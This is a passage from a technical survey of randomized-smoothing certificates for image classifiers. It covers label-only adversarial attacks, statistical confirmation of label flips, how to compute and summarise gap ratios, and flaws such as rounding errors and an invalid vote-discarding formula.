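These objections do not depend on the Certification Aware Attack performing well, and the one about misunderstanding is the most persuasive. The paradox has a limit, however. Suppose a user receives an input with certified radius s and has reason to believe that any tampering was smaller than s. The user cannot tell from the certificate whether someone altered the input, but the original must lie inside the certified ball and have the same label, so tampering cannot have changed the prediction. Users need to see the radius to make this check, so restricting access to certificates would deny this practical use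 to everyone outside the trusted group.

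## Attacking with predicted labels alone

A service that returns only a label gives an attacker neither gradients nor certified radii. Many commercial services work this way, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) names cloud image recognition and biometric systems as examples. The attacker can still use the labels to locate the decision boundary. Label-only attacks start from any input whose label differs from that of the original image x, such as x blended with a lot of random noise. They then bisect the line between that input and x by testing the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. This finds a point on the boundary, but rarely the one nearest x. The attack therefore looks for a direction in which the boundary comes closer to x, moves that way and bisects again.

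Each query is one call to the deployed classifier, which runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and returns the majority label. The attacker never sees the individual votes.

### Three ways of moving along the boundary

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, an attack that estimates which way the decision boundary faces. It adds random vectors of equal length to a point on the boundary and checks the label at each resulting point. It then reverses the vectors that led to the original label and averages them all, so that the average points roughly towards the flipped side. The attack takes a step in that direction and bisects back towards x. The first iteration uses 100 vectors and later ones use more. On an ImageNet image, 100 vectors give a direction whose cosine with the correct one is only about 0.02, even if every label is reliable.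 The attack therefore needs many iterations to make progress, and 2,000 queries are enough for about eight.

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) picks a random plane that contains x and the current boundary point b, without using queries to estimate a direction. If the boundary is a straight line in that plane, the point on it nearest x lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x to b. Along the arc from b, the label stays flipped until that nearest point, then returns to the original. SurFree tests a few angles on both sides and, if one gives a flipped label, bisects along the arc. Turning by 30 degrees shortens the perturbation by 13 per cent, and turning by 10 degrees shortens it by 1.5 per cent.

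*RayS* (2020) considers only perturbations that change every coordinate by the same amount, up or down. It reverses some of the signs, tests the new direction at the shortest radius found so far, and bisects only if the label flips there. Requiring equal changes makes the perturbation somewhat longer in Euclidean norm. On a half-space whose normal vector has coordinates resembling Gaussian draws, the best pattern of signs has a cosine of 0.80 with the normal, so even a perfect search returns a perturbation 25 per cent longer than the smallest one.

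### Random answers near the boundary

All three attacks rely on bisection, which assumes that the same input always gets the same label. Near the boundary of g, a vote over n noisy copies can change from one query to the next. At a small distance t from a flat boundary, the majority is wrong with probability about Φ(−0.8√n·t/σ). With 100 votes, it is wrong on roughly one query in five at t = 0.1σ and fewer than one in a hundred at t = 0.3σ.

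In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and a flat boundary 1.163 away, a label predicted from 100 votes is unreliable within about 0.06 of the boundary, or 5 per cent of the distance to it. On a CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJump halves the interval 18 times. After the first four or five halvings, most of the remaining tests fall in this zone, where the predicted labels are nearly random. Bisection can therefore stop at the wrong place. In this example the place is still close to the right one, because errors are likely only near the boundary and the search moves back towards the point where an error happened.

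Random votes affect the direction estimate more. HopSkipJump's probes are only about 0.0004 long in this example, because short probes give the most accurate direction on a deterministic classifier. Such a small movement hardly changes the vote probability, so the label at the end of a probe depends almost entirely on the randomness of the vote. On a deterministic classifier, the signal matches the sampling error after about 4,800 probes, but by the same calculation it takes about 4 × 10¹¹ with 100 votes per query.

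Longer probes solve most of this problem. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, found that the estimated direction agrees well with the one obtained without smoothing, provided the probes are noisier than the smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, this means probes with a length of about 28, so the method needs a boundary that is nearly flat over a wide area. They also report that HopSkipJump sometimes crashes because a misplaced bisection leaves every probe with the same label.

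Chen and colleagues had encountered the same instability when they attacked region-based classification, a defence that takes a majority vote over points drawn from a cube around the input. They dealt with it by stopping the bisection earlier, once the interval had shrunk to 1 per cent of its starting length, which takes 7 halvings instead of 15 on an MNIST image. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, the attack then did about as well as a gradient attack designed for this defence.

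### How far past the boundary the attacker must go

If the returned label is random, an input near the boundary may be adversarial on one query and not on the next. Maho and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example of level Pₐ as a point xₐ that satisfies

P[ gₙ(xₐ) ≠ g(x) ] ≥ Pₐ,

where gₙ is the majority label over n noisy copies. The probability is over the noise in a single query.

The signed margin h shows how much extra distance this requires. Take two labels, and let s be the vote probability of the new label at xₐ. The new label's vote count is binomial with parameters n and s, and it needs more than n/2 votes to win. For n = 100 that means at least 51. The smallest s that gives 51 or more votes with probability 0.8 is 0.547, which is the 0.8-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters 51 and 50. The margin is R at x and −σΦ⁻¹(s) at xₐ. Since it cannot change by more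 than the distance travelled,

‖xₐ − x‖ ≥ R + σΦ⁻¹(s) = R + 0.12σ.

In the running example, the bound rises from 1.163 to 1.222. Maho and colleagues' own formula uses 51 for both parameters of the Beta distribution, which is exact for 101 votes, and gives 0.10σ. The extra distance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes:

| Votes per query | Extra distance for Pₐ = 0.8 | Extra distance for Pₐ = 0.99 |
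|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12σ | 0.30σ |
| 1,000 | 0.035σ | 0.094σ |
| 10,000 | 0.011σ | 0.029σ |
| 100,000 | 0.003σ | 0.009σ |

The extra distance σΦ⁻¹(s) is also the attack strength used in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. Strength depends only on g, but the level also depends on how many votes the defender takes. For example, a point with strength 0.12σ has level 0.8 if the defender takes 100 votes and almost 1 if the defender takes 10,000.

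### The experiment on ImageNet

Maho and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS on 200 random ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The base classifier was ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network trained on clean images. Smoothing it reduced accuracy by 3 per cent with σ = 0.05 and by 12 per cent with σ = 0.15. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images and smoothed with σ = 0.25. Its accuracy also fell by about 12 per cent, but it had larger certified radii.

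To save queries, they counted a point as adversarial at level Pₐ if at least a share Pₐ of the n votes in one call were wrong, instead of estimating its level from repeated calls to the classifier. This test is much stricter than their definition. To get 80 wrong votes out of 100, each vote must typically be wrong with a probability of about 0.8, which requires moving 0.84σ past the boundary, compared with 0.12σ under their definition. The larger distance is still only 0.04 at σ = 0.05 and 0.13 at σ = 0.15.

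The perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Voting over fewer copies made all three attacks less effective, and RayS, which depends least on bisection, was affected least. Increasing σ lowered accuracy without making the classifier much harder to attack. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was no more robust in these tests than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, despite its larger certified radii. Against RayS, it was less robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 without smoothing.

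Maho and colleagues conclude that a small σ and few votes are enough to obstruct this kind of attack, whereas a large certificate requires a large σ and many votes. Reducing the number of votes lowers the maximum certified radius R and lengthens the perturbations the attack finds. Both changes increase the measured gap ratio, even though r* stays the same.

### Where the factor of 30 comes from

The factor is the ratio of average distortions in one figure to certified radii in another. A ratio of averages can differ greatly from the ratios for individual images. Suppose two images have certified radii of 0.02 and 0.18 and attack distances of 4 and 2. The averages are 0.1 and 3, which gives a factor of 30, but the gap ratios are 200 and about 11.

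The limit of 2,000 queries probably matters more. On an undefended ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues measured these median distances for HopSkipJump on ImageNet:

| Queries | Median length of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 |

The attack had still not converged after 25,000 queries. Interpolating on logarithmic scales gives a median perturbation length of about 5 at 2,000 queries, six times the value at 20,000. Maho and colleagues similarly found perturbations shorter than 5 for half of the images after 2,000 queries with SurFree on an undefended 18-layer network. SurFree's average perturbation length fell from 10.22 at 1,000 queries to 2.72 at 10,000.

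At σ = 0.05, with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the largest radius that smoothing could certify is 0.19. A distance of 5 is 26 times that, and most images have smaller certified radii. One would therefore expect a factor of about 30 from stopping these attacks at 2,000 queries, even if smoothing had not moved the boundary.

Cohen and colleagues' gradient attack is further evidence that the noise-trained network's true r*/R is well below 30 on a typical image. At the same noise level, the attack succeeded within twice the certified radius on about half of the images. Boundary curvature, which Maho and colleagues also discuss, may explain part of the remaining gap, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the weak search.

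### Attacks designed for noisy answers

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured how sensitive the older attacks are to wrong labels. Replacing an MNIST classifier's label with a random one in 5 per cent of queries made the median perturbation 3.5 times as long for HopSkipJump and 34 times as long for the Boundary Attack, an earlier method that takes random steps along the boundary. This noise is harsher than voting noise in one respect, because a wrong label can appear anywhere and send a bisection far from the boundary. The experiment still shows that a weak search alone can make perturbations 30 times as long.

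PopSkipJump replaces HopSkipJump's bisection with a statistical search. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, with unknown centre, steepness and background error rate. After each query it updates its estimates of all three and chooses the next test point where the answer should be most informative. It stops when further queries on the line would outnumber the queries they save in estimating the direction. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how many probes it needs to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a deterministic classifier. For CIFAR-10, its probes are about 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's. When 5 per cent of labels were wrong, its median perturbation on MNIST was only 5 per cent longer than without noise, and it used about 17,900 queries instead of 14,300.

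Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that add Gaussian noise to each input and return the label of that single noisy copy. The majority label over infinitely many such copies is the label of g. They measured distances to g's decision boundary, so the results apply directly to smoothed classifiers. The noise gave "almost no extra robustness" compared with the same network without it. They did not compare the distances with certified radii. The attack needed many queries, up to a million per image at high noise levels. An attacker needs fewer queries against a service that votes over many noisy copies, because the service does part of the averaging itself.

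Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, use the smoothing theorem for attack. Their attacker adds noise to every query and uses the returned labels to compute a lower confidence bound q on the probability of a wrong label. By the theorem, the attacker can then move up to τ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)) in any direction and keep that probability above p, where τ is the standard deviation of the attacker's noise. This resembles the second stage of the Certification Aware Attack, but it needs only labels.

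They tested it on ImageNet against a defence that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each query and does not vote. The average success rate of existing black-box attacks fell from 69 to 25 per cent, while the new attack's stayed at 99 per cent. However, its perturbations are too long to use in a gap ratio, with an average length of 14 or 32, depending on the variant. The attacker's own noise alone has a length of about 9.7.

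More recent work has concentrated on other defences. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) evaluates its attack on adversarially trained networks and on Blacklight, a system that detects suspiciously similar queries. Neither defence takes a vote over noisy copies, so good results against them do not show that the attack works on a smoothed classifier. The 2022 experiment seems to remain the most direct measurement of label-only attacks on smoothed classifiers.

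### Why resistance to these attacks proves little

The clearest reason not to treat a long label-only perturbation as evidence of robustness is the effect of the vote count n. Changing n alters the randomness of the returned label but leaves g and r* unchanged. When fewer votes lead to longer perturbations, the increase comes from a worse search, apart from the small extra distance that level Pₐ requires.

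The defender's vote count n does not hinder a gradient attack in the same way, because an attacker who has the network chooses how many noisy copies to use for each gradient. The defender's n matters only when the attacker submits the finished perturbation, and a smaller n can even help the attacker then. For example, with 100 votes, an input that stops 0.1σ short of the boundary still gets the wrong label about one time in five.

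An attacker who sees only labels can overcome a small number of votes per query, n, by sending the same input repeatedly and taking the majority of the answers. Each answer gives only the winning label, so near the boundary this attacker needs about 57 per cent more votes than one who sees every vote. A limit on queries therefore favours a defender who takes few votes. The comparison would be fairer if the limit counted passes through the base classifier, because 2,000 queries require 200,000 passes at 100 votes per query but 200 million at 100,000 votes per query.

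## Confirming a label flip and measuring the gap

Gradient-based and label-only attacks both end at a perturbed input where a sample of noisy copies seemed to favour a new label. The smoothed classifier g may not actually change its label there, because an attack that keeps the smallest perturbation that appears to work tends to select sampling errors.

Suppose there are two labels and the search tests 20 points, each 0.1σ short of the boundary, with 128 noisy copies per test. The new label's vote probability at these points is 0.46, so each test has a 0.16 probability of showing a majority for it, and the chance of at least one such false flip in the 20 tests is 97 per cent. In the running example, with σ = 0.5 and a flat boundary 1.163 away, a false flip would give an attack distance of 1.113, about 4 per cent too short. The relative error is larger for an input with a vote probability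 of 0.6. If the boundary is flat there too, R and r* are both 0.127, and a false flip gives an attack distance of 0.077. The gap ratio would then be 0.6, which would look like a failure of the certificate.

### Testing the final point on fresh noise

The remedy is to hold the perturbation fixed, draw noise that the search never used, and count the votes again. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* does the same when it tunes a low-compute substitute for a certificate, choosing a threshold with one set of noise vectors and validating it with another. Both stages can use the same images, because the bias comes only from reusing the noise. An attacker can likewise choose the perturbation by any method, even a biased one, as long as the confirming votes use new noise.

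With two labels, the hypothesis to reject is that the new label's vote probability at x + δ is at most one half. If that were true, the probability of k or more votes out of n would be at most

P( Binomial(n, 1/2) ≥ k ),

which is the one-sided p-value. If 540 of 1,000 fresh copies receive the new label, this p-value is about 0.006. The two-sided version, which Cohen and colleagues use in their prediction procedure, doubles it to about 0.012. Neither passes a threshold of 0.001. If 5,400 of 10,000 copies receive the new label, the share is the same, but the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁴ and the flip passes easily.

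At a one-sided threshold of 0.001, the new label needs about 55.0 per cent of 1,000 votes, 51.6 per cent of 10,000 or 50.5 per cent of 100,000. To have an even chance of passing, the perturbation must go beyond the boundary by about 0.13σ, 0.04σ or 0.012σ respectively. In the running example, confirming the flip with 1,000 votes lengthens the perturbation by about 5 per cent, and with 100,000 votes by about 0.5 per cent.

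A failed test does not prove that the flip was false. The attacker can move slightly further in the same direction and test again with new noise, but each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the attacker has to divide the failure probability among the attempts, as the same paper notes for repeated validation. Adding votes to a failed test until it passes also gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

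With more than two labels, the new label can win without a majority. The test then uses only the votes for the original label and for one rival, chosen before the fresh draw. Suppose 1,000 copies give the rival 300 votes, the original label 200 and all other labels 500. The rival has 300 of the 500 relevant votes, and the p-value is about 5 in a million. Showing that one rival beats the original label is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack needs a separate test of its target against every other label.

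*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports apparent label flips that failed a retest. Its classifier counts a vote only if the network is confident in it. Six perturbed CIFAR-10 images seemed to change label when screened with 50,000 noisy copies each, so the researchers retested them with a million fresh copies each. On one image, the original label still led by 7,754 votes to 7,157. On another, the new label led by 12,135 to 11,556, but the p-value of 0.00009 was about ten times the threshold, which was strict because the study divided its failure probability among 114 tests. The screen was weaker than its size suggests because few votes were confident. At the retest's rate, 50,000 copies of the first image would have given only about 750 votes for the two labels.

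### Certifying and attacking the same inputs

A gap ratio needs a certificate and a confirmed flip for the same input and the same smoothed classifier. A measurement can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the test inputs before running the attack. Set aside those that g labels wrongly or that CERTIFY cannot certify, and report how many there are.
2. Run CERTIFY on each remaining input and record R.
3. Run the minimum-distortion attack with the same network and the same σ.
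4. Confirm the final perturbation on fresh noise, lengthening it if necessary.
5. Record the length of the confirmed perturbation. If the attack found none, record a failure and the largest budget it tried.

The perturbation's length and the certified radius must use the same norm and pixel scale. If the attack code works with pixel values from 0 to 255 and the certificate with values from 0 to 1, the gap ratio is wrong by a factor of 255. A subtler error is to measure the perturbation after the network rescales each colour channel, as most networks do. On CIFAR-10 this usually means dividing by roughly 0.25, which makes the perturbation appear about four times as long. The feasible-sets study adds the noise on the 0-to-1 scale, before this rescaling, and does not clip the noisy copies.

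Saving the perturbed image as an ordinary image file rounds every value to a whole grey level. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the rounding error typically has a length of about 0.44. If the attack has to work on a saved file, the attacker should confirm the label flip and measure the perturbation on the rounded image.

### Medians, averages and failed attacks

The median gap ratio is a good main summary, provided that failed attacks count as infinite ratios, because a failed attack gives no upper bound on r*, however large its budget. The percentage above R is the gap ratio in another form.

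The following seven images are invented. Attack 2 is weaker than attack 1 and fails on two more of them.

| Image | R | Attack 1: distance | Attack 1: ratio | Attack 2: distance | Attack 2: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.20 | 20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.8 | failed | – |
| E | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.0 | failed | – |
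| F | 1.00 | failed | – | failed | – |
| G | 1.20 | failed | – | failed | – |

Different summaries of these same invented results disagree:

| Summary | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio, successes only | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Median ratio, successes only | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Median ratio, failures counted as infinite | 2.0 | infinite |

When failures are counted, the median ratio is 2.0 for attack 1, and attack 2 has no finite median because it failed on more than half of the images. Dropping the failures makes attack 2, the weaker attack, appear to find smaller perturbations, with a median ratio of 1.6 against 1.8, because the images it failed on had larger ratios.

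Image A accounts for most of both means, though its perturbation is only 0.19 longer than R. Its ratio is also unstable. At σ = 0.5 and with 100,000 votes, a new draw of the noise would typically give an R between 0.008 and 0.012, and so a ratio between 17 and 25. The median hardly depends on such an image. Anyone who wants a mean should set a minimum R in advance and report how many inputs fall below it.

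A ratio of averages can also be too low. Attack 1's average distance over its successes is 0.83, and the average R of all seven images is 0.63, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Every individual ratio is higher, because the attack failed on the two most secure images, so they count only toward the average R.

Curves of accuracy against radius avoid dividing by R. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of all test inputs that g labels correctly and for which R exceeds r. The empirical accuracy is the share that g labels correctly and for which the attack has found no confirmed flip of length r or less. The true robust accuracy lies between the two curves, apart from the allowed statistical errors. At r = 0.7 in the invented example, the certified accuracy is 3/7 and the empirical accuracy under attack 1 is 5/7. The difference is due to images C and D, which are not certified at that radius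 and for which the attack found no confirmed flip within it.

The curves include inputs with R = 0 and failed attacks without special treatment, and a weaker attack correctly produces a higher empirical curve. But they do not show which certified radius belongs to which attack distance, so a study should also publish the individual pairs. The precision of the median ratio depends on the number of inputs. With 100 images, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about the 40th to the 61st smallest ratio, which can be a wide range.

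### A flip inside the certified radius

A confirmed flip at a distance below R contradicts the certificate, so either the measurement or the certificate is wrong. The easiest explanation to test is an unlucky sample in the certificate or the confirmation. Repeating both with fresh noise usually shows whether that was the cause. The size of the discrepancy also helps identify the cause, because an unlucky sample rarely overstates the radius by much. At p = 0.99, with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the chance of overstating R by more than 1 per cent is about one in a million. A flip at 80 per cent of R therefore needs another explanation, unless R is close to zero.

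Errors in the code are the next possible cause to check. The attack may have used a different σ or pixel scale from the certification, clipped the noisy copies, or compared the base classifier's label on the clean image with g's label on the perturbed one. The theorem also requires each output of f to be independent of earlier calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A network left in training mode can break the same requirement, because the outputs of some layers then depend on the other images in the batch. Running the whole procedure on a linear classifier, for which R = r*, exposes many of these mistakes. The gap ratio for that classifier should be slightly above 1.

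The random numbers may be faulty too. If eight parallel processes start from the same seed, they draw identical noise, so 100,000 votes contain only 12,500 independent ones and CERTIFY computes too tight a confidence bound. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) deliberately altered one bit in every 64 inside the random number generator, which made the procedure overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the American standards institute. Passing a standard test therefore doesn't rule out a faulty generator, and it makes sense to repeat the certification with a separate generator from a trusted source.

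### Rounding errors that invalidate a certificate

Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits how computers round numbers. It takes a number z, subtracts a fixed number a = 210/255, adds a again, and returns 1 if the rounded result equals z exactly.

If the computer made z by adding noise to a and rounding, subtracting a from z and adding it back almost always gives z again. If z is a noisy copy of another number, the result often differs from z in the final digit. The classifier can therefore detect which input the noise was added to, even though the noise is much larger than the rounding error.

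At σ = 0.5, practically all of the 100,000 noisy copies of the input a received label 1, and Voráček and Hein obtained a certified radius of 1.26. Yet only 46 per cent of the noisy copies of the input 0 received label 1, so g assigns that input label 0. The two inputs are 210/255, or about 0.8, apart, which is well inside the certified radius. The 1.26 comes from a loose confidence bound, and the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound gives a radius of 1.9.

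The theorem's proof relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby inputs. After rounding, the two sets of possible noisy copies differ slightly in each coordinate, and these differences accumulate over an image. Voráček and Hein found pairs of CIFAR-sized images, at most 2/255 apart in each value, where a noisy copy of one has about a 2 in 10 million chance of being a possible noisy copy of the other. They built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has an adversarial perturbation of length 1 or less. They warn that a company could fake certificates this way for a test set it knows in advance.

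These classifiers were all designed to fail. When Voráček and Hein tested ordinary image classifiers, they found that certificates that account for rounding were very similar to the usual ones. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain a flip found in a normally trained network, though it deserves more attention at half precision, where the errors are around 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. Voráček and Hein's corrected procedure adds almost no running time for images with whole-number grey levels, so using it is the simplest way to rule out rounding.

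### Radii computed from retained votes only

Sometimes the code and the random numbers are sound, but the theorem does not cover the classifier. The feasible-sets study, from September 2026, examines classifiers that discard some noisy copies and take a vote among the rest. Suppose a classifier discards nine copies out of ten, and 90 per cent of the retained copies receive label A. The theorem applies to the probability that a noisy copy is retained and receives label A, which is 0.09. Using p = 0.9 in σΦ⁻¹(p) gives a radius that the proof does not support, because the share of retained copies changes as the input moves.

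A one-dimensional example shows the error. Let σ = 1, and let the classifier discard every noisy copy between −1 and 1, label those below −1 as 0 and label those above 1 as 1. By symmetry, the label changes at zero. At x = −0.1, a noisy copy falls below −1 with probability 0.184 and above 1 with probability 0.136. Label 0 therefore gets 57.6 per cent of the retained votes, and the incorrect radius is Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.191, almost twice the true distance of 0.1. Using the two probabilities without dividing by the retained share gives

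½( Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136) ) = ½( −0.9 + 1.1 ) = 0.1,

which is exactly right.

The researchers then attacked the released CIFAR-10 classifier of AuditVotes, a method that discards noisy copies on which the network's highest softmax score is 0.9 or less. They selected 128 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, without looking at the classifier's output. For 107 of these images, the released formula gave a positive radius at σ = 0.25. They ran projected gradient descent from four starting points per image, with 150 steps and 256 noisy copies per step. They then used 50,000 copies to select the best candidate for each image, which left 12 apparent flips. They tested these with 250,000 new copies at both the original and the perturbed image, and adjusted the threshold for 2,432 possible comparisons.

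All 12 label flips passed the confirmation check. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* reports that the perturbations were 86 to 99 per cent as long as lower bounds on the claimed radii. The gap ratios are therefore below 1, which is impossible for a valid certificate. In one case, the label changed at a distance of 0.320, although the claimed radius was at least 0.371. The count of 12 is specific to this attack and these images, and the remaining radii could also be wrong.

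A correct calculation keeps the discarded copies in the total, which needs no further runs of the network and leaves the classifier's labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the released formula gives a certified accuracy of 60 per cent, while the correct calculation gives 32 per cent. Ordinary smoothing of the same network, with no copies discarded, gives 39 per cent, so the apparent benefit of discarding uncertain votes came entirely from the invalid formula.

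### Certified and attacked accuracy side by side

Some recent papers report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, but the two sets of numbers do not always measure the same thing. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, May 2026) presents a defence called HyCAS, which limits how strongly each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input and adds fresh randomness inside the network on every pass. The paper reports both measures for two medical data sets, NIH-CXR (chest X-rays) and HAM10000 (photographs of skin lesions). The certified figures below are for σ = 0.25. The attack is AutoAttack, with budgets of 8 and 16 grey levels per pixel value.

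| Data set | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, 8/255 | Under attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR | 81.6% | 61.9% | 38.6% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 74.4% |
| HAM10000 | 97.2% | 60.5% | 35.4% | 74.6% | 65.8% | 53.1% |

The two halves of the table use different norms. The certified radii are Euclidean lengths, while the attack limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 12.2. A certified radius of 1.0 covers a change of only about two thirds of a grey level in every value. Dhar and colleagues use this mismatch to explain the wide gap at large perturbations. They attribute the gap at small perturbations to conservative certificates, but the mismatch affects that comparison too.

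The accuracies without perturbation also disagree. On HAM10000, HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 97.2 per cent at radius 0 but an accuracy of 74.6 per cent before the attack. This 23-point difference suggests that the two experiments used different classifiers, labels or test images, so subtracting one column from another would be meaningless even if they used the same norm.

It is also unclear whether the attacks targeted the smoothed classifier. The main text specifies 20 attack steps, and five restarts for one of the attacks, but does not say whether the attacks averaged gradients over the noise or judged success by majority vote. On NIH-CXR, accuracy falls by less than three points at 8/255, which could mean that the classifier is robust or that the randomness weakened the attack. These figures therefore do not give an upper bound on g's robustness.

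On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Dhar and colleagues report 8.5 per cent certified accuracy at radius 2.0, whereas standard smoothing with 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 0.95. HyCAS has a second certificate, equal to a quarter of the difference between its two highest average logits, which has no such limit. If the larger radii come from this certificate, they apply to the label with the highest average logit, which may not be the label with the most votes.

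The ImageNet comparison probably lists the results for ordinary smoothing under the wrong radii, which exaggerates HyCAS's advantage. At σ = 0.5, the table gives certified accuracies of 45.9, 36.8, 28.7 and 0 per cent at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Cohen and colleagues published almost the same figures for radii twice as large. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* supports their figures, reporting certified accuracies of 47.6 per cent at radius 0.5 and 41.1 per cent at 0.75 with the same type of network and noise level.

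*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also tested its own certificates, which need little compute, against PGD-RS, an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. The certificates are allowed to wrongly approve up to 5 per cent of inputs on average, and the error rate stayed below that limit under attack. The test checked the certificates at fixed radii and did not search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it gives no gap ratio.

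## Why the certified radius falls short of the attack distance

A confirmed gap ratio above 1 can have five causes. The certified radius may be small because it is computed from a finite sample of votes, because it treats all rival labels as one, or because it has to hold for every base classifier with the same vote probability. The attack distance may be large because the attack has to keep every pixel value valid, or because it did not find the nearest boundary.

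These effects multiply. Write R₁ for the one-sided radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) with pA known exactly, R₂ for the general radius with pA and pB both known, and r_px for the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation that keeps every pixel value valid. Then

gap ratio = (R₁/R) × (R₂/R₁) × (r*/R₂) × (r_px/r*) × (attack distance/r_px).

No factor can be below 1, apart from the small chance that sampling overstates R. A separate experiment can isolate each of them:

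| Cause | Factor | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sampling | R₁/R | Certify the same images again with many more votes |
| The shortcut pB = 1 − pA | R₂/R₁ | Compute both radii from the same large set of votes, or use two labels, where the factor is 1 |
| Worst case over base classifiers | r*/R₂ | Use a classifier whose r* is known, or apply a tighter certificate to the same classifier |
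| Valid pixel range | r_px/r* | Run the same attack with and without the pixel limits |
| Weak attack | attack distance/r_px | Attack a classifier with a known boundary, then add noisy copies, steps and starting points |

A gap ratio of 2 can be the product of several modest factors. For example, if sampling contributes a factor of 1.02, the shortcut 1.2, and the pixel range and the attack 1.1 each, the worst case contributes only the remaining factor of 1.35.

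### Sampling and the shortcut

Finite sampling usually matters little once there are 100,000 votes, except for images near the ceiling. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples for 100 ImageNet images in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, the ordinary certified radii stayed almost the same.

The effect of the shortcut is harder to separate from the effect of sampling, because the general formula has to divide α among several bounds. Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping labels. They draw 100 noisy copies and form three groups: the top label, the runner-up and all the others. If the others together received more votes than the runner-up, their most frequent label gets its own group, and the step repeats. They then use a fresh sample to compute one bound per group. On ImageNet, this usually takes 3 to 5 bounds instead of 1,000.

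Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 votes per image. At low noise levels, where one label gets most of the votes, the one-sided radius certified more images than the general formula with a bound for every label. At high noise levels, the general formula certified more. Grouping came close to the better of the two at both levels. They conclude that better confidence intervals do not fully explain the gap.

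### A ball in many dimensions

The remaining loss on the certificate's side comes from assuming the worst case. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out that the certificate depends only on p. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, notes that the base classifier can be arbitrarily irregular. Two networks with the same p therefore get the same radius, even if one has a flat boundary and the other a strongly curved one.

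To see how large the shortfall can be, let f return the original label inside a ball centred on x and the other label outside it. Let σ = 0.5, and choose the ball's radius so that p = 0.99. The certified radius is then 1.163, as in the running example, whatever the number of coordinates d.

The true robust radius depends on the length of the noise. The squared length ‖ε‖² is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. Its mean is therefore σ²d and its standard deviation σ²√(2d), and for large d it is nearly Gaussian. To contain a share p of the noisy copies, the ball needs a squared radius of about

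σ²( d + Φ⁻¹(p)√(2d) ).

Moving the input by δ changes a noisy copy's squared distance from the centre to

‖ε + δ‖² = ‖ε‖² + 2δᵀε + ‖δ‖².

The middle term averages to zero, so the typical squared distance grows by ‖δ‖². The vote is tied when this growth has used up the ball's margin over the average noise, which happens at ‖δ‖² ≈ σ²Φ⁻¹(p)√(2d). Hence

r* ≈ σ(2d)^(1/4) √Φ⁻¹(p), and r*/R ≈ (2d)^(1/4) / √Φ⁻¹(p).

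The ratio grows with the fourth root of the dimension. The table compares this approximation with values from the exact distribution of ‖ε + δ‖², which is noncentral chi-squared.

| Input | d | Radius of the ball | R | r* | r*/R | Fourth-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 1 | 1.29 | 1.163 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| 7 × 7 image | 49 | 4.33 | 1.163 | 2.59 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| MNIST | 784 | 14.8 | 1.163 | 4.89 | 4.21 | 4.13 |
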